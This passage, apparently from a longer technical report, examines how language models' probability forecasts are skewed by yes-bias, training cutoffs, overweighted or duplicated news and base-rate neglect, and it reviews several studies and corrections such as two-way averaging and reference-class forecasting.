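Removing the brackets from the formula gives Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100. This is the amount by which the sum of the two answers exceeds 100%, and swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives 60% to both success and failure has a Skew of +20 without favoring either. If half of such ventures succeed, a model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure is strongly optimistic, but its Skew is zero. So Skew measures yes-bias directly but doesn't detect optimism that is consistent across the two questions.

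The labels can be misleading, as one of the paper's own examples shows. GPT-5.4 gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because its Skew is −8, even though the model gave passing more than three times the probability of failing. Two-way averaging would raise the estimated chance of passing to 76%.

Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by splitting Skew into the distance of each average answer from 50%. For GPT-5.4-mini, both averages are above 50%, which they describe as joint inflation rather than directional optimism. The table converts their figures for six models back into average probabilities. It also gives the two-way average, which removes a yes-bias but keeps any optimism.

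| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Two-way average for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Once the yes-bias is removed, the six models differ by only 5 points. Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimists by Skew and Sonnet as a pessimist, but Haiku and Gemini Pro gave success a slightly lower probability than Sonnet did. Four of the six models gave failure a higher average probability than success.

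The split can't show which answers are wrong, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks, but they assume the true probability is 50% for both. If 43% of such projects succeed, Sonnet's success estimates are right and its failure estimates are about 8 points too low.

The bad outcome is also usually the one worded with "not", as in "does not pass the exam", so a positive Skew could partly reflect how models handle negation. Also asking for the probability that the student "fails" and "does not fail" would separate the effect of the word "not" from the effect of the outcome being bad. Until someone does this, the results are best read as evidence of a yes-bias in 14 of 16 models, and they don't show whether any of the models is optimistic.

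### When most questions resolve No

Forecasting questions often ask whether something specific will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. A model that gives low probabilities to such questions may be biased toward no, or it may have learned that these events usually don't happen. Comparing its average forecast with the share of events that happened isn't enough to tell which, as an example with four invented models shows. Each model forecasts a set of questions on which 25% of the events happen.

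| Average for the event | Average for its reversal | Total | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 100% | Nothing on average |
| 25% | 60% | 85% | A no-bias hides an overestimate |
| 35% | 85% | 120% | A yes-bias of 10 points |
| 35% | 65% | 100% | A consistent overestimate |

Someone who asks only the ordinary questions can't distinguish the two models that average 25%, or the two that average 35%, but the reversed questions separate them. Two-way averaging would lower the yes-biased model's average forecast from 35% to 25%, leave the consistent overestimator's at 35%, and raise the no-biased model's from 25% to 32.5%.

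PaLM 2 is much like the model with the hidden overestimate. Judging from the scores that Pratt and colleagues report, about a quarter of their 78 events must have happened, so PaLM 2's average of 25.3% looks almost perfect. Its two-way average is 32.5%, close to the human market's 32.8%, and both are too high for these events. PaLM 2's bias toward no happened to cancel the overestimate, which helped it get a better Brier score than the market (0.122 against 0.133). In the full set from which these events came, 40% happened, so the same average forecast would have looked much too low.

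Correcting PaLM 2's bias by averaging each forecast with the one implied by the reversed question would probably have worsened its score. The original forecasts scored 0.122 and the implied ones 0.181, for an average of 0.152. Averaging the two forecasts for each event improves on that average by a quarter of their mean squared difference. To beat 0.122, the two forecasts would typically need to differ by about 34 points, but the average forecasts in the two sets were only 14 points apart.

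Pratt and colleagues suspected that PaLM 2 scored well because many of the events didn't happen. To allow for this, they proposed a weighted Brier score, which averages the score for events that happened with the score for those that didn't. The market did better on this measure, with 0.175 against PaLM 2's 0.196. But forecasters also get a worse weighted score for correctly expecting most events not to happen. If 25% of events happen, a forecaster who always gives 25% has a weighted score of 0.313, while one who always gives 50% has 0.25. Because the weighting favors forecasts that are too high, PaLM 2's worse score isn't evidence that its forecasts were too low. The evidence for its bias toward no is that its answers totaled 86%.

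An intercept fitted to outcomes combines any bias toward yes with the model's errors about base rates. The effect of wording can be measured separately by also asking each question in reversed form.

### What two-way averaging removes

Two-way averaging fully removes a bias only if it is equally strong in both wordings. Averaging two answers also reduces noise. On any one question, the averaged forecast's Brier score is better than the mean score of the two wordings by a quarter of the squared excess of the answers' sum over 100%. For the answers of 70% and 45%, the excess is 0.15, so the score improves by 0.0056. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the better of the two wordings. For a single pair, two-way averaging is also the smallest change that makes the answers consistent.

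If only one wording is biased, averaging can make a good forecast worse. Suppose the right forecast is 70%, and a model answers 70% to the original question but 45% instead of 30% to the reversed one. The reversed answer implies 55% for the original question, so the average is 62.5%, which is less accurate than the original forecast.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measures the bias on plain and negated statements separately, without needing to know any individual answer. It uses texts to which exactly one of three labels applies, so the probabilities for "the label is X" should average 33.3% over the three labels, and those for "the label is not X" should average 66.7%. The paper tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the total for a statement and its negation averaged 105%,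 the same as for Jev. But Jev's excess came mainly from the plain statements, whose probabilities averaged 4.7 points too high, while Qwen's came mainly from the negated ones, which averaged 4.6 points too high. Two-way averaging would reduce Jev's average error on the plain statements from 4.7 points to 2.0, but it would move Qwen's average on them from 0.9 points too high to 1.9 points too low.

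A reversed question also needs careful wording. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people may hear "Is the label not X?" as a leading question. The question and its reverse must together cover every possible outcome. In a three-candidate race, "Will the challenger win?" is not the reverse of "Will the incumbent win?" Asking about each candidate separately makes a yes-bias add up across the answers, as it did when Jev's probabilities for the three labels totaled 114%.

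*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested two-way averaging directly on three small open models. It used 24 artificial cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, so neither wording needed the word "not". The models still gave inconsistent answers. The inconsistency was two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing, so it wasn't just general sensitivity to wording.

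Averaging repeated answers didn't remove the inconsistency between wordings either. Imel and Qi gave Llama-3.2-3B the evidence and asked it each question 80 times. The sums of individual pairs of answers differed from 100% by an average of 18 points, and averaging the 80 answers to each wording only reduced the difference to 17.

Imel and Qi then fed the models' answers back to them over five rounds, as in a simulation of people influencing one another. Two-way averaging improved the Brier score averaged over the two wordings for all three models, but in the last round it beat the better wording for only one. Llama, for example, scored 0.071 with one wording and 0.345 with the other, so averaging the two gave a worse score than using the better wording alone. Still, a developer usually doesn't know in advance which wording is better, and averaging protects against choosing the worse one.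 This test used only six cases and let errors build up from round to round, so it is weak evidence about single forecasts of real events.

Two-way averaging leaves other errors in place even when both wordings are equally biased. An overconfident model can give 90% to an event and 10% to its reversal, and averaging doesn't change those answers because they are consistent. An outdated fact or a poor choice of reference class also affects both answers consistently.

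### Asking both questions at once

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its reversal 45%, the bettor could sell bets that pay 50 cents on each at those prices. The bettor would collect 57.5 cents and pay out 50 whatever happened, a sure profit of 7.5 cents per dollar staked. Across 15 recent models forecasting stock returns, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores.

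Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its reversal in one prompt reduced inconsistency, and that asking about all 14 related events together nearly eliminated it. This doesn't show that the bias was gone, because a model that has just written 70% can write 30% to make the two add up to 100%, whether or not 70% is a good forecast. Two-way averaging should use separate sessions, because a second answer calculated from the first adds no information.

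Adding irrelevant notes to the prompt also increased inconsistency, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased it significantly. A developer who adds personal remarks to only one version of a question will therefore measure the effect of those remarks along with any yes-bias.

Some models may already be consistent enough that two-way averaging does nothing. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that people had answered before the vote. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite often failed to total 100%, while GPT-5's almost always did. However, GPT-5 was trained long after the result of that election was known. On the ForecastBench questions used by Yuan and colleagues, the totals for its successor,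 GPT-5.1, typically differed from 100% by about 22 points.

### Why one fixed correction can't serve every model

Asking every question twice doubles the cost, so a developer may prefer to subtract a fixed amount from every forecast. The table shows why no single amount would work for all models.

| Model and setting | Average total for an event and its reversal | Study |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, prediction-market events | 86% | Pratt and colleagues |
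| GLM-4.7-flash, invented scenarios | 117% | Cho and Koshiyama |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented scenarios | 92% | Cho and Koshiyama |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | 105% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, internal probabilities | 74% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, without the source text | 118% | Imel and Qi |
| Qwen3-4B, with the source text | 89% | Imel and Qi |

The 16 models in OptimismBench have an average Skew of +7.5, which suggests subtracting about 3.7 points from each forecast. If the bias is equal in both wordings, this correction would reduce GLM-4.7-flash's bias toward yes from 8.3 points to 4.6, but it would nearly double Sonnet's bias toward no, from 3.9 points to 7.6.

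Even a correction specific to one model may stop working when the prompt or the method of obtaining probabilities changes. Qwen3.8-27B was biased toward yes when it wrote out its probabilities, but strongly biased toward no when Li and colleagues read the internal probabilities of its first word. Qwen3-4B's bias reversed when Imel and Qi restored a source text that the simulation had stopped showing it. Adding news articles to a forecasting prompt is a similar change, so developers should measure the bias with the articles included.

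Measuring the bias takes little work because it doesn't depend on outcomes. If the totals for individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, asking 100 questions both ways gives the average total with a standard error of 2 points. An average well away from 100% reveals a bias, but a fixed correction works well only if the individual totals are similar. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, Qwen3-4B's totals averaged 119%, with an average of 135% for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 102% for claims they had refuted. Subtracting 9 or 10 points from every answer would leave much of the bias in the first group and create a bias toward no in the second, whereas two-way averaging adjusts each claim by its own total.

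## Training cutoffs and the overweighting of recent news

People use the term "recency bias" for two errors that need opposite remedies. A model without news forecasts from information that stops at its training cutoff, so an outdated fact can spoil the forecast. Neither rewording the question nor averaging repeated runs will reveal this error, and the model needs newer information to correct it. A model with news may give the latest articles too much weight relative to long-run patterns, and it needs to rely on them less.

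Human recency effects resemble a model's overweighting of news, but not the effect of its training cutoff. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, as recent ones usually do. A model without news has nearly the opposite problem, because people go on writing about events for years, so its training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) calls over-reliance on historical data "nostalgia bias". Adding news to the prompt produces something closer to availability, except that a search engine, not memory, determines which examples the model considers.

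### How forecasts age after the cutoff

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) measured how accuracy changes over time. They used language models to turn news articles from 2020 to 2024 into 31,510 questions, about half true-or-false and half with four options. Eight models then answered the questions without being given any news. Two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had also helped to produce the questions. The table gives the share of four-option questions that four of the models got right. Random guessing would get 25% right.

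| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

GPT-4's accuracy on these questions fell by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it. That contrast isn't typical. Across five models with known cutoffs and two kinds of question, accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after it in four of ten comparisons, including GPT-4 on true-or-false questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely fell between 2022 and 2024, although its knowledge aged by two years.

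Missing facts don't fully explain the decline in accuracy over time. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations, though the later questions may have been harder. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, which helps explain why Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy fell to 36% on true-or-false questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

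Later studies disagree about how quickly forecasts get worse after a model's training cutoff. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that accuracy and Brier scores worsened gradually from month to month on questions from May to August 2025. But Li and colleagues found no such decline in the test of Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and a better 0.183 on questions resolved from the end of June 2025, after its cutoff. Two Qwen models also improved, by 0.021 and 0.030, and Li and colleagues place both periods after those models' cutoffs, so the later questions were probably easier. Passing the cutoff therefore seems to have hurt Opus 4.1's forecasts very little. The exception was prominent events, which were no harder to forecast than obscure ones before the cutoff but were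 harder after it. Where a model's error does jump at its own cutoff, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports for GPT-5.1, the model has probably memorized answers from before that date.

In principle, missing news should make a forecast less certain without pushing it in a known direction. Suppose a candidate leads by 6 points, and the gap between leads at this stage and the final margin has a standard deviation of 6 points. The candidate then has an 84% chance of winning. If leads also drift with a standard deviation of 2 points a month, a model whose latest poll is nine months old should give 76%, and one whose latest poll is 27 months old should give 69%. Correcting a model that still gives 84% takes a slope of about 0.7 after nine months and 0.5 after 27.

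### When news helps and when it hurts

On balance, news makes AI forecasts more accurate. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that opened after each model's training cutoff. Letting the models search articles published before a simulated forecast date raised their accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%.

The effect may depend on the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

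| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

With only 25 questions per subject, these differences are rough, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 62%. The study's Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score there was 0.40. If its figures were probabilities of "yes" that matched its answers, each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.34. GPT-4.1 probably often stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, as GPT-5.2 did on Kalshi.

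Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and found cases in which the models gave recent news more weight than history, treated a rumor as evidence, or shifted the meaning of a term. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, the model gave a 34% chance, citing the index's difficulty passing 6,000 and the few trading days left. It gave 54% when the prompt included news snippets that described the index as "flirting with 6000" and mentioned record highs and strategists' targets of 6,100. The index finished below 6,050, so the news worsened the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.29.

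One outcome can't prove that 54% was too high, but a rough calculation supports the lower figure. If the index stands at 6,000 with three trading days left, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, it has about a 32% chance of finishing above 6,050. Record highs and strategists' targets hardly change that chance, because traders have read the same articles and the price already reflects them.

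In the rumor example, headlines that US tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150% changed a model's answer from no to yes, but no such tariff took effect by the deadline. In the example of the misread term, a model correctly took "MATS" for an academic program until its search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The search caused that failure, so it isn't really recency bias. The three examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Karkar and Chopra chose cases in which a right answer became wrong, but in finance and sports, wrong answers more often became right.

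Other research finds that models react too little to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items to compare how far models and human forecasters changed their forecasts. The models changed theirs much less. However, they had at most 8 billion parameters, and each saw a single news item, while the human change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened. Giving the models the whole sequence of news didn't consistently help. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some models beat market prices well before an event resolved, but the market adjusted rapidly to new signals and was most accurate near the end, which also hints that models react slowly. A general rule to discount the news would make forecasts worse where models already underreact.

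### Repeated coverage and rumors

A more specific problem is counting repeated reports as separate evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20%, and a certain news report is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. The report raises the probability to 43%. If two other newspapers reprint it, the probability should stay at 43%, but someone who counts all three as separate evidence arrives at 87%. Economists call this mistake "correlation neglect" when people make it.

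Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They then showed models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, judged 6% of the claims true after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% wasn't statistically significant. When a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini judged none of the claims true. This was an overcorrection, because three reprints are at least as strong evidence as one report, after which Gemini had judged 64% of the claims true.

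Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran two small models with a news search on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved yes. One model's forecasts averaged 20% when the system kept no articles and 46% when it kept three to five. Some of that difference may be justified, since likely events may attract more coverage. In a cleaner comparison, on the same questions, adding the news search raised the average forecast of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 49% and worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. The model's AUC still rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.722, so the articles seem to have contained a little information. But they also made the forecasts much too high, perhaps because news articles seldom report that an event did not happen.

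Lu and Zhang also added invented articles that all supported "yes". One article raised the average forecast by 13 points, five by 22 and ten by 27. Some increase is reasonable, because agreement among independent reporters is evidence. But the increase was the same whether the articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website, which is harder to defend.

Models do discount hearsay somewhat. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model setups new information about everyday scenes, either as something the reader had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 setups, the hearsay version moved the probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 points less, but in several setups it also moved them in the wrong direction more often. Nobody knows the right discount for these scenes, so the result can't show whether the models trusted rumors too much. People also discount sources they distrust,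 but psychologists found in the 1950s that this discount fades with time.

### False recall

A model can also misremember events from before its cutoff. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall how 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 had ended. For each question to be forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked what the model remembered about them. Compared with a partly correct memory, in which the model knew the outcome but got details wrong, each wrong memory among the ten was associated with an increase of about 0.020 in the forecast's squared error, and each missing memory with an increase of 0.007.

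The difference makes sense because a model that remembers nothing about a country's past elections can fall back on a general base rate, while one that wrongly remembers the opposition winning has false evidence for a particular outcome. But the data are observational, and poor coverage of a subject in the training text may cause a model both to misremember and to misjudge it. The results also seem to come from questions that had already resolved, and the models may have known some of the answers. A separate test on open questions measured distance from the market price and didn't distinguish wrong memories from missing ones.

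Bhaskara and colleagues call a wrong memory confident if the model named an outcome when it could have said that it didn't remember. The models still gave wrong memories less extreme probabilities than they gave correct memories.

### Why a recalibration curve can't fix these errors

Two forecasts of 70% can need opposite corrections. In the first, the event has a base rate of 20%, and the model reached 70% by counting three reprints of one report as separate evidence. Each reprint multiplied the odds by 2.1, so counting the report once gives 34%. In the second, the model started at 50% and moved to 70% after an official announcement. If it moved only half as far as it should have on the log-odds scale, the right forecast is 84%.

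A recalibration curve has to give both forecasts the same new value. If the two kinds are equally common, the best value is about 59%, which lowers the average avoidable loss only from 0.074 to 0.063. The right forecasts would remove all of it, but finding them requires information about the evidence. One way to use that information is to let the slope depend on it:

logit(p′) = m + a(x) · (logit(p) − m)

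Here m is the log-odds of the base rate, and a(x) is a slope that depends on x. The variable x describes the evidence, using features such as its age, source and number of independent reports. In the example, the slope should be 1/3 for the reprinted report and 2 for the official announcement.

### Corrections that use more than the probability

No published test seems to have used the time since a model's training cutoff as an input to a correction. This input would also be imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond its stated cutoff, and that some developers give no date. For a system that searches for news, the age of the newest relevant article is probably a better input than the time since the cutoff.

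The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator built by Dai and colleagues improved forecasts by using the question along with the probability. But it doesn't use the articles or their dates. If two forecasts of 70% answered the same question, it would correct them in the same way, even if one was based on a rumor and the other on an official announcement.

Lu and Zhang tried to improve source quality by keeping only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection. On ordinary news, this improved the Brier score only from 0.250 to 0.248, though a publisher's frequency is a crude measure of its quality. They got a better score, 0.222, by having the model make one forecast from each article and one without any article, then taking the median. That was still worse than the 0.159 the model scored without news.

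Metales and colleagues tried to keep sources independent by removing detected copies before a model saw the evidence. In a test with claims inserted into real news articles, this cut the share of copied false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted from about 60% to 7%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell by 10 percentage points. The test measured judgments about whether claims were true, not forecasts. Instructions are less dependable than removing copies. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition could reverse models' preference for credible sources, and that prompting didn't sufficiently prevent this but additional training did.

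Telling a model to count each source once may make its probability estimates worse, even if it follows the instruction. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on artificial problems with two sources and three reports from each. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth one report if they are copies, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and three if their errors are independent. When the errors were independent, the instruction increased the mean squared distance from the right probability by 0.044 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent, but improved its accuracy by about as much when the reports were exact copies.

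*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the most complete correction of this kind. Its system sets a base rate before looking at any evidence. A model then rates how strongly each article supports each outcome, without seeing the other articles or making a forecast. The system keeps one article from each group with a common source, gives less weight to ratings that vary when it repeats the request, and combines the rest with the base rate using Bayes' rule. It did better on most measures than a model that read all the same articles at once. Removing the grouping by source raised the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158 on FutureX, a benchmark of questions about future events.

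Murphy also tried a version of the ForecastBench system that used Bayes' rule to combine a model's ratings of the evidence, but it was less accurate than letting the model revise its own forecast after each search. Adding base rates to the prompt made almost no difference to that system, perhaps because its searches already found better data. Grouping by source is therefore the better-supported part of *LEAP*'s design, and a developer can add it to an existing system by removing copied articles before the model reads them.

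## Asking for base rates and reference classes

A forecaster who starts from a base rate is less swayed by a vivid news story, because they are adjusting an estimate already based on past cases. Reference-class forecasting makes this a standard procedure. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined it in 1979, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo developed it for business decisions, and Bent Flyvbjerg applied it to the costs of railways, roads and bridges.

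### How reference-class forecasting works

Suppose a planner expects a new rail line to cost £100 million. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases, such as completed rail projects.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that 58 rail projects had cost an average of 45% more than estimated.
3. Adjust for the case by deciding where in that distribution the new project belongs.

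In 2004, Flyvbjerg helped write guidance for Britain's transport department that recommended adding 40% to a rail project's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. That would make the planner's budget £140 million or £157 million. The 45% figure measures the planners' original error, so it doesn't show how accurate budgets became after the correction.

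Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a rule for the third step, which is to move away from the class average only as far as such judgments have proved accurate in the past:

corrected estimate = class average + r · (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If the planner expects an overrun of 5%, the class average is 45% and r is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 37%.

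The method counters what Kahneman called the inside view, in which people imagine how their own project will unfold and ignore how similar projects turned out. A related error in probability judgments is base-rate neglect. In the best-known demonstration, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says that a cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but people most often say 80%, as if the city had equal numbers of each. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes that some psychologists dispute how general this error is, and that people in other experiments made the opposite error of moving too little from the base rate. A reminder about base rates would make that opposite error worse.

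### When two classes give different rates

Any case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. Suppose 10% of no-confidence motions in a parliament pass, but the rate is 40% for motions against minority governments and 5% for motions in a government's first year. These rates alone don't determine the chance that a motion will bring down a minority government in its first year.

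Both classes are reasonable, and neither contains the other. A forecaster could use only motions that fit both descriptions, but if there have been just three, their pass rate is nearly worthless as an estimate. Another option is to combine the two rates. The overall pass rate is 10%. Minority status multiplies the odds of passing by 6 and the first year multiplies them by 0.47, which gives a combined estimate of 24%. This assumes that the two facts are independent, both among motions that passed and among those that failed.

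One run of Murphy's forecasting system shows the same problem. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The system first found that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and lowered its forecast from 50% to 5%. It then read that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised the forecast to 65%. It finally settled on 28%, reasoning that websites with static maps take one to three years to update. The name didn't appear in time. The system had treated the case first as a renaming attempt, then as a map after an official order, and finally as a website that is slow to update.

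Forecasting with a base rate still requires judgment, and how much depends on how the developer uses the rate. A model that is only told to think about base rates has to choose the reference class, remember its rate and adjust for the case. If the model is given the rate, it only has to make the adjustment. If it looks the rate up, it still has to choose the class, but it can rely on records instead of memory.

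### Telling a model to think about base rates

There was some reason to expect a reminder to help. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that people and models do better when a problem gives counts, such as 10 people in 100, instead of percentages.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested such reminders along with many other prompts. They used 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024 and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models' training cutoffs were all months before then, and they received no news. A control prompt only asked for a probability, and 37 others added or changed an instruction. The table gives the estimated change in Brier score for nine of the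 37, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

| Prompt | Instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Echo | Repeat the question before answering | −0.006 |
| Multiple reference classes | Estimate a rate for several classes and weight them by relevance | −0.004 |
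| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Anchoring warning | Don't let initial values or assumptions influence the forecast | +0.001 |
| Round-number warning | Don't favor round numbers unnecessarily | +0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers and choose the best | +0.033 |

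After correction for the number of prompts tested, only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made forecasts worse. The three warnings about bias either didn't help or made forecasts slightly worse. The overconfidence warning didn't even make the models less confident. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 percentage points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 without it.

The two best prompts came closer to significance than the published figures suggest, because Schoenegger and colleagues appear to have corrected the p-values twice. The test statistic for the frequency-based reasoning prompt is −2.56, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 before correction and 0.13 after. Their table lists 0.128 as uncorrected and 0.774 as corrected. For the base-rate-first prompt, the p-value should be about 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after.

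A simpler analysis, also preregistered, did find significant improvements of 0.019 for frequency-based reasoning and 0.016 for base rate first. But it treats nearly 400 forecasts on only 100 questions as independent. If a prompt changed all four models' scores on any given question by the same amount, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the t-statistic for base rate first would shrink from −2.97 to about −1.5.

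Some of the apparent gain may also not come from base rates. Merely repeating the question improved the score by 0.006, about half as much as starting from a base rate did. Every prompt was compared with the same control forecasts, so a few unlucky control forecasts would make all the prompts look better.

If the base-rate gain is real, it probably came from more than a general lowering of the forecasts. The prompt reduced the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%, which helps when most events don't happen. But it also increased the standard deviation of the forecasts from 18.5 to 20.7 points, which would have worsened the Brier score by about 0.009 if the extra spread were unrelated to the outcomes. The lower average could offset this and still produce the observed gain only if about 5% of the events happened, so some of the extra spread was probably related to the outcomes.

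The Bayesian prompt seems to have added mostly noise. It increased the standard deviation to 25.0 points. If the extra spread were unrelated to the outcomes, this would worsen the score by 0.250² − 0.185² = 0.028, nearly all of the 0.030 observed. This prompt also starts from past frequencies, so the starting point is unlikely to be the problem. It then adds a series of numerical updates, and without any news, the models had to supply the evidence for those updates from memory.

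In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two models that reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy. Combining base rate first with step-by-step reasoning left the score unchanged to three decimal places, although each had improved it by 0.011 in the first study. Combining base rate first with frequency-based reasoning improved it by only 0.004. The only significant effect was again harmful, a worsening of 0.023 from a prompt written by superforecasters that asks for the odds of the event under several related conditions. Like the Bayesian prompt, it requires a chain of numerical estimates.

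These models are now about two years old, and no replication on current models appears to have been published. The result may not hold for newer models, which may already consider base rates without being told to, or may know more of the relevant rates and use them better when reminded. The study is also weak evidence about systems that search for news, where a reminder could affect what the system looks for as well as how it reasons.

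### Giving the model the rate

OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama's test of invented scenarios, includes 15 items that state a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate. On these items, every model repeated the stated rate and showed none of the bias seen in the other scenarios (0.00). Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias arises when a model has to construct a probability rather than retrieve one.

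Repeating a given number is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A model that is given "25%" can answer 25% for acceptance and 75% for rejection by copying the number and subtracting it from 100. The two answers then add up to 100%, so the measured bias is zero whether or not 25% is a good forecast. A real applicant has grades, references and a chosen subject, and may belong to a class with a very different acceptance rate, but a model that ignored these details would still have zero measured bias.

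A harder test would state a base rate, then add a detail about the case and measure how much the model's estimate changes. Cho and Koshiyama measured such changes without stating a rate. Adding one sentence with a favorable detail, such as a company founder's ten years of industry experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Nobody knows how large these changes should be, because the scenarios have no outcomes. The base-rate problems in Jhang's test have right answers, but a model can calculate them, which it can't do for a real company or applicant.

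For real questions, how much a base rate can help depends on how far it is from 50%. If events of a certain kind happen with probability q, always forecasting q instead of 50% improves the expected Brier score by

0.25 − q(1 − q) = (q − 0.5)².

The table applies this to base rates that Murphy calculated for ForecastBench questions.

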